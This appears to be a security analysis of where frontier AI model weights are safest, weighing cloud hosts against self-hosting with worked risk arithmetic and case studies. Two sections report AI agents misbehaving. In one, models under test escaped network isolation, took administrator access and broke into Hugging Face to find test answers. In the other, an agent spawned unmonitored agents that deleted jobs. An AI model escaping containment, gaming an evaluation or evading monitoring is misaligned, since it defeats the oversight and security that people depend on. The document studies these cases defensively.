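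People who already had legitimate copies leaked Llama and Miqu, so neither leak required an intrusion. There is no confirmed case of an intruder stealing frontier weights from either a developer's own facility or a rented one, so we can't judge which is safer by counting thefts.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its AI models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

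Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Neither account lists model weights as taken.

The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems matters more for the security of frontier weights. By 19 July the agents had full administrator access to a research cluster and had reached credentials for cloud services. A human thief would want this kind of access before looking for weights. OpenAI (2026) says, in a 28 July update to its first public statement on the incident, that it quarantined the weights of the research model most responsible by deactivating and encrypting the model and restricting researchers' access to it. The company also announced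 tighter control of access to weights in general, citing the incident and the abilities of its next model.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the activity earlier. Agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and one internal team saw signs of this late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, eight weeks after the agents first gained internet access.

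Hugging Face, a much smaller company, contained the attack on its own systems within days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the whole attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face had an easier job in one respect, because an outsider running thousands of commands in its production systems was plainly hostile. OpenAI was deliberately running agents that attack software, so its staff had to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. A large cloud provider watching the same machines would probably have found that distinction even harder to make, because it would have known less about the test.

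The incident was a failure on the developer's side, *d* in the two-part model, rather than a failure of self-hosting. OpenAI describes its test environments as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and the agents got out by exploiting another company's software that OpenAI ran itself. Neither a better host nor a data centre owned by OpenAI would have prevented this, because the agents would have started inside either one.

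The attack also passed through Modal, a specialist AI cloud, where one agent took over an application that a customer had left open to the internet without protection. Early reports said that the agent had got into Modal's systems, but according to Forlini, Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. The customer had made the mistake, and could have made the same one on Amazon's cloud.

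### How secure the developers are

Estimates of developers' security on RAND's scale come from individual experts, not from inspections. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, judged in May 2025 that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were getting to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still much lower. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry trying to make SL5 possible within three years. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier developers at roughly SL3, which would stop criminal gangs and many insiders but not a state.

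The review did find some measures from higher up the scale. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run, which is part of RAND's SL4 benchmark. It also limits how fast data can leave its systems, but it enforces that limit in the network, and SL4 calls for limits in hardware. There is less public detail about OpenAI. A few such measures are encouraging but don't amount to SL4.

Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A thief who can take the model from a laptop does not need to attack a data centre, whoever runs it. For a developer with this problem, removing the weights from laptops is more urgent than choosing a host.

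### Running a data centre of one's own

The best argument for self-hosting is that it can remove the need to trust an outside company's technicians, its other customers and the control plane that manages them all. Most of the tenant-isolation faults that SemiAnalysis found would matter less in a building with one tenant, because no other customers would be on the network to exploit them. Thiergart argues that making a system more complex gives attackers more to target, and that SL5 will require developers to simplify their systems radically. A company that runs only its own models has a better chance of doing this than a cloud that sells hundreds of services.

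A developer that runs its own systems still needs people to replace broken chips, install firmware and hold the keys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people at an outside host could reach the weights and that each has a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. A developer that needs only 20 such people, all equally trustworthy, would lower this to 2.0%. But if it is a young company whose weaker hiring and supervision raise each person's chance to 0.5%, the total returns to 9.5%.

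The company would also have to build a good deal that a hyperscaler already has, including guards and controlled entrances, a way to check servers before they arrive, firmware updates, a separate network for managing the machines, a key system, and staff who can answer an alarm at any hour. Some of the faults in the GPU clouds came from skipping this kind of work to open quickly, and an AI developer racing its rivals would face much the same pressure. It wouldn't be exposing other customers, but an undivided network and a shared administrator key would let an intruder who got into one machine reach the rest.

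Reaching the higher security levels takes much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need this protection to start planning now for buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks, which can each take years. Their advice is about protecting research ideas, but protecting weights requires the same kinds of buildings and people. Thiergart gives some of the practical reasons for the delay. Official US security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and hardly any of its leading engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

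Protecting weights may disrupt research less than protecting ideas. Researchers need to discuss their ideas to do their jobs, but few of them need a complete copy of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security to conflict more with productivity when a company protects ideas. A developer could lock the weights in a closed building and let researchers elsewhere work with the model through a narrow connection, which would avoid the move to the desert.

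The largest developers can afford this. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. But a company that needs chips this quarter may have to rent them, even if it would prefer its own building. RAND's advice to rely on large platforms still holds for most small developers, at least for protection against ordinary criminals.

The comparison also depends on what the model is for. A developer can't fully disconnect a building that serves a public chatbot, and Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model could still serve customers at SL5. Models that only the developer's staff use are better suited to a disconnected building. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that security improvements should start with these models, because they may be more capable than the public ones or lack their safeguards, and that the most dangerous should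 be protected against OC4 attackers. A developer could keep such a model on its own machines and rent cloud capacity for its public one, without storing either model in both places.

It is unknown whether any developer's own data centre currently gives that protection. No public test like SemiAnalysis's covers one, and the intrusions described above reached messaging systems, contractor accounts and research software. The argument that self-hosting protects better against the strongest attackers therefore relies on how a simple, closed facility ought to perform. Most of the evidence against self-hosting comes from mistakes that young companies have made elsewhere.

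## More copies of the weights in more places

Serving a model to the public, rather than only to the developer's staff, takes many chips, often in several countries, and each site needs its own copy of the weights. Large clouds make it easy to add sites. If each site gives a thief another chance, the added risk could cancel out the security a developer gains from a hyperscaler's guards and engineers.

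### How one model becomes many copies

The developer stores a master file of each finished model, plus backups, and a cloud storage service usually keeps several replicas of every file so that a broken disk doesn't destroy it. To serve customers from a new region (a cloud provider's term for a group of data centres in one area), the developer normally stores another copy there. Otherwise, the chips in that region would have to load terabytes of weights over a long-distance link whenever a server restarted.

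Chip memory holds many more copies than storage does. A frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so a group of accelerators shares one copy, and a busy site runs many groups. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 64 accelerators, so a site with 6,400 could hold up to 100 complete copies in memory, besides the stored files. The copies in memory disappear when the power goes off, and no single chip holds more than a small part of the model.

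The number of sites is a better measure of the risk of theft than the number of copies, which exaggerates it. Someone who can read the memory of one group of chips can probably read the next group's too, so the hundredth copy in a building adds very little risk. A new site adds more because it has its own doors, technicians, servers and settings.

### Estimating the number of sites

Developers rarely reveal which buildings hold their weights, but cloud providers publish the regions where customers can use each model. In February 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through all three hyperscalers, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Habryka had already inferred from the wide range of regions offering Claude that its weights were in many Amazon and Google data centres.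 A newly announced partnership suggested the same about Microsoft's data centres.

The inference is reasonable, but a region on the list doesn't necessarily hold the weights. A provider can accept a request in one region and forward it to chips in another. The list can also understate the number of sites, because a region usually contains several data centres and more than one may run the model. Suppose a provider offers a model in 20 regions. If 15 of them forward all their requests to the other five, and those five each run the model in one building, the weights are at five sites. If all 20 run the model in three buildings each, the weights are at 60 sites.

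Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical weights despite their different names, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited customers, while Fable 5 has broader filters to block dangerous requests. The filters are separate programs, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. Restricting who may use Mythos 5 helps prevent misuse through Anthropic's service, but it doesn't reduce the number of places where someone could steal the weights.

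A developer can avoid most of this copying by not selling a model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an internal-only Anthropic model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic does not need to put such a model in every region where it has customers.

Some extra sites are also much safer than others. Anthropic offers versions of Claude trained further for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance. These versions have their own weights, which Anthropic also has to protect, but those weights are probably among the hardest to steal.

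### What another site adds to the risk

RAND lists targeting additional, less secure copies as one way to steal weights. A thief who can't get into the best-guarded data centre may find the same weights in a less secure one, or in a forgotten test folder. RAND therefore advises developers to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access.

Having few copies of the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone is monitoring them. rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others without the usual permission checks, and all of them were outside the company's automated monitoring. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs, probably by mistake. A developer that moved all its weights onto such a cluster would have centralised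 them, but would not have met RAND's advice to monitor the systems that hold them.

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much the number of sites could matter. Suppose a model is at 50 sites and a given attacker has a 0.1% chance each year of stealing it from any one of them. If the sites fail independently, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

If the sites' only weakness is a flaw they all share, the chance of theft stays at 0.1% however many sites there are. Real sites have both shared and separate weaknesses. If each of 50 sites has a 0.05% chance of a fault of its own, and there is also a 0.05% chance of a fault that opens them all, the total chance is 1 − 0.9995^51, or 2.5%.

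Physical access is mostly a local problem, since a technician who removes a drive in one building can't remove drives in the other 49. An unpatched server or a storage folder that someone accidentally makes public in one region is also a local fault. Faults that can affect every copy include a stolen password that works in every region and a flaw in the serving software that the developer installs everywhere. A break-in to a provider's login system is in between, because it could expose the copies in all of that provider's regions but not those on other clouds.

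Extra sites therefore help some attackers more than others. A criminal gang that has stolen an engineer's password gains little from a fiftieth site if the password already gives access to the other 49. A state that can recruit technicians or send people into buildings gains more, because it can pick the site where its agents have the best chance of success.

The sites are also unlikely to be equally secure. If one of the 50 has a 2% chance of theft and the rest stay at 0.1%, the total rises to 6.7%. Closing that site would lower the total to 4.8%, while closing ten of the others would lower it only to 5.8%. According to rud.is, Anthropic warned in its August report that attackers will have more to target as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is not equally mature. A developer may therefore take on more risk by adding a poorly run specialist cloud than by adding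 several more regions at its hyperscaler.

Suppose a developer could serve all its customers from three of its own buildings. If the 50 cloud sites fail independently, their total annual risk of theft is 4.9%. The three buildings would match that with a 1.7% annual risk each, about 17 times the risk at a single cloud site. If the cloud sites only fail together, each building's annual risk would have to be about 0.03% to match theirs. The comparison depends on how strongly failures at different sites are linked, and there is no public data on that.

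A developer that served the same regions from 50 of its own data centers would create as many copies of the weights as one that used 50 cloud data centers. The number of copies is therefore a reason to serve a model from fewer places, and it counts against the cloud only if cloud hosting leads developers to use more places.

### Controls that follow the copies

A developer can respond by applying the same controls wherever it sends the weights. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote in a comment on Habryka's post that Anthropic extends its "ASL-3" protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, without exceptions.

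AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's own scale and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the standard is meant to protect weights against criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. It doesn't cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

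Clinton is well placed to know what Anthropic requires but didn't explain how the requirements are applied at particular providers, saying that partnerships were off limits. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, outside partners must have controls equivalent to Anthropic's, including audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gets access to deployed models. The list doesn't mention limits on outgoing data, though Anthropic doesn't present it as complete.

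Two-person authorisation is one of the stronger controls. An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief who takes over one account therefore still has to fool or recruit somebody else. The permission also expires automatically.

Nevo's example of 50 employees shows how much this could help. The chance that at least one of them would leak the weights is 64%, but the chance that at least two would is 26%, and those two would still have to find each other.

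That assumes the second person checks the request. Anthropic has seen its staff become less careful about approving commands written by Claude Code, because they have to do it often and almost none of the commands are malicious. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer, so the problem may be milder. The approval system also can't stop someone who goes around it, such as a host's technician who can reach the machine directly.

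Other controls work through the cloud's own identity and storage systems, so a developer can apply them in many regions at once. Anthropic's February report lists three that are useful against stray copies and stolen logins:

- Storage rules stop anyone from writing weights to locations outside the company's security perimeter.
- Staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
- The cloud refuses sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations, even with a valid login.

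Uniform rules should reduce local mistakes, since no regional team has to design its own protection, but an error in a uniform rule can expose every site. In the arithmetic above, uniform rules lower the 0.05% chance of a fault at each site and may raise the 0.05% chance of a fault that exposes them all. They are probably still worth adopting, because a security team can check one rule much more thoroughly than 50 versions of it.

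If the developer also encrypts its stored copies and keeps the key elsewhere, the number of copies matters much less than the number of machines that can obtain the key. Withdrawing the key makes every copy still encrypted with it unusable, but doesn't affect copies that a thief has already decrypted.

Controlling the encryption keys works best for backups and idle copies. A site that serves customers needs the key because its chips have to use the weights. Keeping the host from reading the weights at that stage takes special hardware. Anthropic's 2025 report mentions encryption only briefly, and the hardware security keys it discusses are for logging in, not for decrypting the weights.

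Outsiders can't check how well all these controls protect every copy of the weights. The August 2026 report again lists ten controls, according to rud.is, but Anthropic has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying the six. The secrecy is reasonable because a thief could use the caveats to find weaknesses, but a control's appearance on the list therefore doesn't prove that it works fully at every site.

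### Slowing the weights on their way out

Frontier models' weights are so large that defenders can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Under such an egress limit, a thief who has got past the other defences still has to spend a long time copying. Anthropic introduced egress limits in 2025 and called them preliminary and more experimental than its other controls.

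One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second moves it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, the same transfer takes 9.3 days. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the table also shows a three-terabyte model.

| Outgoing speed | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 3 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
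| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 28 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 278 days |

A model can serve many customers under a fairly low limit on outgoing data because text takes up so little space. A token is about four bytes of English text, so a site that produces a million tokens a second sends out roughly 32 megabits a second, ignoring network overhead. A limit of 10 megabits a second would be far too low for this site, but a limit of 50 would leave about 18 to spare. A thief using only that spare capacity would need about five days to copy a terabyte. A model that produces images or video would need a higher limit.

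The developer also has to deliver the weights to each new site. Taking a month to send a three-terabyte model would keep customers waiting, so the systems that distribute weights need a faster outbound connection. A thief who can pose as a new site, or redirect a genuine delivery, may be able to use that connection. Every new region and every new version requires another delivery, so running a model in many places gives the thief more opportunities.

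Spreading the weights across many sites also weakens limits on outgoing data. If an intruder can read the weights at ten sites, each with its own limit of 10 megabits a second, they could copy a different tenth of the model from each and steal a terabyte in 22 hours instead of 9.3 days. The developer could catch this by adding up the traffic from all the sites, but that is harder when the sites belong to several companies. The intruder could also shrink the model before copying it by storing each weight less precisely. A version a quarter of the size would take 2.3 days to copy from a single site, with some loss of quality.

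An egress limit mainly delays theft, so somebody still has to notice the copying and stop it. OpenAI's agents first got internet access eight weeks before the company discovered the Hugging Face intrusion, and in that time a connection of 10 megabits a second could have carried about six terabytes. Setting up a limit may be as valuable as the delay it causes. Anthropic reports that doing so forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intruders.

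Someone who controls the network, such as an administrator at the host or an intruder with the same powers, could raise a limit on network traffic or create a route around it, and might also be able to falsify the traffic records. The hardware limit in RAND's SL4 benchmark would stop a remote intruder from changing the setting, but it would not stop a technician from replacing the device.

The egress limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out of the building. Someone who walks out with a one-terabyte drive in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits a second, faster than any connection in the table. If the drive is encrypted, the thief still needs the key. But Habryka argues that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a running machine, which an egress limit wouldn't prevent.

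Specialists disagree about what such limits can achieve. In 2024, RAND expected models to keep growing and their size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. But hardware limits belong to SL4, one of the levels its interviewees disagreed about. Some thought SL3 was enough, so they had little reason to want such a limit. Others thought OC5 operations were unstoppable, so they could expect little from it.

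In 2025, Anthropic hoped that its limits on outbound traffic would eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It also saw them as a step towards keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, if that became necessary. In its February 2026 report, it claimed only that the limits make theft slower and easier to detect. That seems right for a gang working over the internet, provided somebody is watching the traffic. For stopping an attacker with the host's powers, the limits are much weaker on a rented network than in the developer's own building, where the developer's staff run the switches. But a developer that runs its own network still has to stop those employees from raising the limits.

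## Provider staff and executives who could reach the weights

A host's staff may be able to bypass other controls as well as egress limits, for instance by opening the servers or changing the access records. A developer that rents machines therefore has to consider who works for the host and what each of them could do alone. An insider acting alone is an OC3 attacker on RAND's scale, but a state can bribe or threaten the same person as part of a much larger operation.

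### Four kinds of access

Someone at a cloud provider might have permission to use the weights, control of the machines that hold them, access to the room where those machines are kept, or authority over people who have any of these.

| Kind of access | Who at a host might have it | What it could give | Controls that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised access to the weights | An engineer helping the developer install its model on new chips | A complete copy, if the engineer can get it out | Few permissions, a second person's approval, egress limits |
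| Administrative access to the machines | Staff who run storage, logins or the virtualization layer | Stored files, the memory of running machines, or a false permission | Servers without an administrator login, keys that the developer holds, logs that administrators can't edit |
| Physical access | Technicians, guards and builders | Drives, or a chance to tamper with a running server | Locks, cameras, working in pairs, encryption |
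| Power to order others | Executives and senior managers | All of the above, through other people | Outside audits, the law, employees who refuse or report it |

The developer has the most control over authorised access, because it grants the permissions. It knows who has them and can see each request. Someone with permission to use the weights may still be unable to copy them, for instance if they work through a program that runs the model without exposing its files.

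Administrative access is harder for the developer to see. An engineer who repairs a storage system has no reason to read customers' files but may be able to. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's Nitro servers and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim that its staff can't log in to them. That closes one important route, but it doesn't settle what the people who run the login and storage systems could do, since they may not need to access the servers.

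A technician who removes an encrypted drive still needs the key to read it, so a running server is a better target. Its chips must have the weights in usable form, and even hardware that encrypts memory doesn't fully protect against someone who can tamper with the machine. But a frontier model is spread over many chips, so the thief would have to read the weights from all of them or copy the files while the servers were loading them.

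An executive probably can't carry out a theft personally and may not even know which buildings hold the weights. But an executive can tell an administrator and a technician to work together, and tell the people who would notice to ignore it. Many internal controls work by requiring more than one person to defeat them, but two-person approval offers little protection if both people report to the manager who wants the weights.

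### A theft ordered from the top

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued for worrying about provider executives in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Much of the discussion that followed concerned the wording of Anthropic's policy, but the participants' points about access and motive are relevant to any developer that uses a cloud provider.

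Claude runs in ordinary commercial data centres. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras there, or records the host couldn't alter showing who had touched the machines. Even with such records, he thought, Anthropic would struggle to confirm that the cameras covered the right servers or that the servers were where the host said they were. He argued that a senior executive at the host could therefore send in a corporate espionage team to steal the weights. The team might make small changes to the access logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new server to a different machine. Habryka expected that a competent team with a running machine to itself could extract the weights without much difficulty.

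Jason Clinton replied that Anthropic applied the same protections in clouds as everywhere else. That is reassuring about ordinary criminals, but much less so about a host's administrators, because ASL-3 doesn't cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with an executive's backing. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the policy change excluding such insiders had addressed the concern.

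Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, disputed the claims about both access and motive. He didn't think that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but weren't authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he wasn't confident of this. He also doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

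Habryka answered that a thief doesn't need authorisation, and that the relevant people were those who could physically or digitally reach the machines. This seems right for counting possible attackers, but Karnofsky's distinction still matters for estimating how many would succeed. A guard who can enter the building or a network engineer who can change the routing may not be able to extract a model without help. An executive could provide that help, so Habryka's argument is much stronger for a theft ordered by an executive than for one by an employee acting alone.

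### How many people and how likely

The numbers in the exchange are personal guesses. Habryka guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people, counting the hosts' staff, had access to systems that process Claude's weights. From reading Anthropic's policy, he and the people he had asked had assumed the number was 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's own employees would outnumber the outsiders in this group. Habryka later suggested that hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, had both the opportunity and a motive.

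The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people could reach the weights, as an example with invented probabilities shows. If each of 2,500 people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and they acted independently, the chance of at least one theft would be 22%. For 75 people it would be 0.7%. If most of the 2,500 could not steal the weights alone, and the average chance across the whole group was 1 in 100,000, it would be 2.5%. A developer can therefore reduce this risk by cutting the number of people with access or by making sure that no one can steal the weights alone.

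Habryka also guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three hyperscalers had an espionage team capable of such a theft. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. An attempt could fail, so the chance of a successful theft would be lower, at about 3% a year if half of all attempts succeeded. That year has now passed with no confirmed theft, but this is weak evidence, because a host that had stolen a rival's weights would try hard to keep it secret.

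In a parallel discussion on X, Habryka sketched how such a theft might look worthwhile. If 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, and stealing a competitor's weights raises its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, the theft is worth about 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of being caught, the theft is worthwhile if getting caught would cost less than 30% of the company's value; with a 50% chance, that threshold falls to 6%.

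This calculation leaves out that the executive who has to give the order would risk prison, while most of the gain would go to shareholders. Habryka replied to this kind of objection that executives do sometimes commit crimes under pressure, and he compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The Volkswagen case shows that a large company can do something both illegal and disastrous for itself, but not how often one would steal from a customer.

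Using the stolen weights would create more witnesses. A host couldn't openly sell a copy of Claude, so it would have to study the model in secret or use it to improve its own models. Its researchers would probably wonder where the model had come from. If 20 people had to know, and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting the theft within a year, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 36%. A company might involve fewer people, or tell most of them a false story, but it would get less out of the weights.

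The motive could still grow, because Karnofsky made an exception for AI far more advanced than that of November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hyperscalers have a stronger motive than most alternative hosts because they develop AI models. A specialist GPU cloud that only rents out chips has little use for a customer's weights, except to sell them. But it may also have less to lose, and fewer people who could object to an order to steal them. Moving from a hyperscaler to a specialist cloud could therefore reduce the risk of theft by a competitor while raising the risk of theft by a dishonest employee.

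### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Court records describe in detail how Linwei Ding, an employee at a hyperscaler, stole AI secrets without orders from his superiors. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, which serve both Google and its cloud customers. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the chips and the software that ran them.

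Ding took files for nearly a year, starting in May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files covered Google's AI chips, its custom network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips.

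Google already had many of the controls a developer would want from a host. It restricted the most sensitive files to staff whose work required them, used two-factor login and logged uploads to outside storage. A data-loss prevention system, which watches for confidential material leaving the network, monitored certain transfers. Automated tools and analysts also compared employees' building entries with their login locations. Copying through Notes helped Ding avoid immediate detection. Google's records contained the uploads, but nobody recognised them as theft.

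On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files, this time to a second personal account. Google noticed and questioned him within a week. He said he had wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads. Google found those only around 29 December, 19 months after the first, once it had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Ding also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, and therefore after signing the statement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

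The building records were also wrong, because a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a US office on three days in December while he was in China. Google discovered this by checking camera footage from the entrance, which neither Ding nor the colleague controlled. This supports Habryka's doubts about relying on a host's access logs, since it took only a favour from a colleague to falsify the badge records.

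A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there wasn't enough evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge left the theft convictions in place and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is now appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

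The judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet the thief went unnoticed for a long time, which is bad news for anyone who relies on a host's monitoring. An insider with training and support from an intelligence service might do considerably better.

However, Ding didn't take model weights or a customer's data, and the charges don't depend on whether he could read either. His method, pasting text into a notes app, also wouldn't have worked for weights. As plain text, 14,000 pages come to roughly 40 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is about 25,000 times as much.

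A weight thief would gain more from copying his slow pace than his method. A terabyte spread over the 346 days between his first and last uploads in that period comes to 2.9 gigabytes a day, or an average of about 0.27 megabits a second. Even an egress limit of 1 megabit a second would allow this, so defenders would have to add up an account's transfers over months to catch it. But a thief that slow would risk ending up with an outdated model.

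Ding was a Google employee stealing Google's own secrets, so the case counts against Google as a developer as much as it does against Google as a host. A similar engineer at a company with its own data centre could have had the same access, probably with less monitoring. The case is good evidence that a hyperscaler's controls can miss a trusted employee for a long time, but not that they miss more than a smaller company's would.

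### Microsoft's engineers in China

A customer may not know who has administrative access. In 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, Microsoft had US citizens with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervise the foreign engineers' work.

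The escorts often lacked the technical skill to do this. For example, an engineer might propose a long series of commands that repairs a fault and also copies an encryption key. An escort who doesn't understand the commands would see only the repair. Two-person control adds little security if the first person can easily mislead the second. The same problem could arise if a guard supervises a technician at an AI data centre.

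The engineers' location mattered more than their nationality. Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data, and experts told ProPublica that a citizen or company there would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. A state with that power can pressure a cloud provider's existing staff instead of recruiting a spy.

The Defense Department had missed all this through three administrations. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained didn't mention the company's operations in China or any foreign engineers. Few customers have more reason than the Pentagon to check who maintains their systems. An AI developer may understand the technology better than the officials did, but it would still depend on the host to describe its own and its subcontractors' support staff honestly.

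After the first reports, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, which serves other agencies. The company declined to say whether the replacement engineers would be based in the US. In September 2025 the department banned its technology suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. The records should help investigators, but as with Google's records of Ding's uploads, someone has to read and understand them.

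These reports describe an opportunity to spy on government systems. They aren't evidence that anyone used it, or that engineers in China could reach the weights of an AI model. But they weaken the argument that a host which works for the government must have excellent insider controls. A developer can't assume that the staff who work on its systems are better vetted than those who worked on the Pentagon's. It should ask for the locations and employers of everyone with administrative access, and for the right to be told when these change.

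Smaller hosts and private data centres have this problem too. A specialist GPU cloud may pay another company to maintain its network, and a developer with its own building may let a storage manufacturer log in remotely to fix a fault. But a developer that runs its own facility can at least decide who gets such access.

### Developers have insiders too

Renting from a cloud provider adds provider staff who could reach the weights, without removing any of the developer's researchers. It may remove the developer's own data-centre technicians, if the developer closes its building. Defenders of cloud hosting can fairly point out that the developer's own employees are also a danger, and often a greater one, because they know which files matter and some of them need to work closely with the weights. But that danger remains whichever host the developer uses, so it doesn't cancel the concern about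 the provider's staff.

The extra people at a host matter more when the developer tightly controls its own staff's access. Adding ten people at a host, each with a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights, barely changes the 64% risk from the 50 employees in Nevo's example. But if the developer cuts its list to five people and reduces each one's chance to 0.2%, its own staff pose a 1% risk, and the same ten people at the host double the total to 2%. A developer that has tightened its own access may therefore have half of its remaining insider risk at another company.

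The host's staff should be easier to restrict, though. Thiergart warned that dividing up information as strictly as US government programmes do would reduce AI developers' productivity too much. But a technician who replaces a broken power supply doesn't need to know anything about the model, so the host can keep most of its staff away from customers' data without slowing down research, provided the systems let them make repairs without wider access.

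A developer's chief executive already has a legitimate say over the weights, but a cloud provider's executives may want the developer to fail. The developer can't dismiss them or monitor their messages, so it has to rely on contracts, auditors and the courts. Self-hosting removes these executives from the list of people who could reach the weights. This is a good reason for a developer mainly worried about theft by a competing cloud company to keep its most valuable model in its own building.

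Using a separate host can also make it harder for insiders to steal stored copies. If the developer keeps the keys, a dishonest employee at either company can reach only the files or only the keys, and a thief needs both. If, for illustration, each company's protection had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other's, the chance of both failing would be 0.01%. A developer that stores both the files and the keys itself can assign them to different teams, but those teams still report to the same management.

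## What past breaches of large providers show

In some of the best-known intrusions into large cloud providers, the intruders used a stolen key, a guessed password or a customer's misconfigured setting and, as far as anyone knows, had no help from the provider's staff. Researchers have also found flaws that would have let one person into almost every customer's account. Most of these cases involve email and databases rather than AI models, but weights hosted in a cloud are protected by the same kinds of logins, keys and permissions.

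### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email hosted on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

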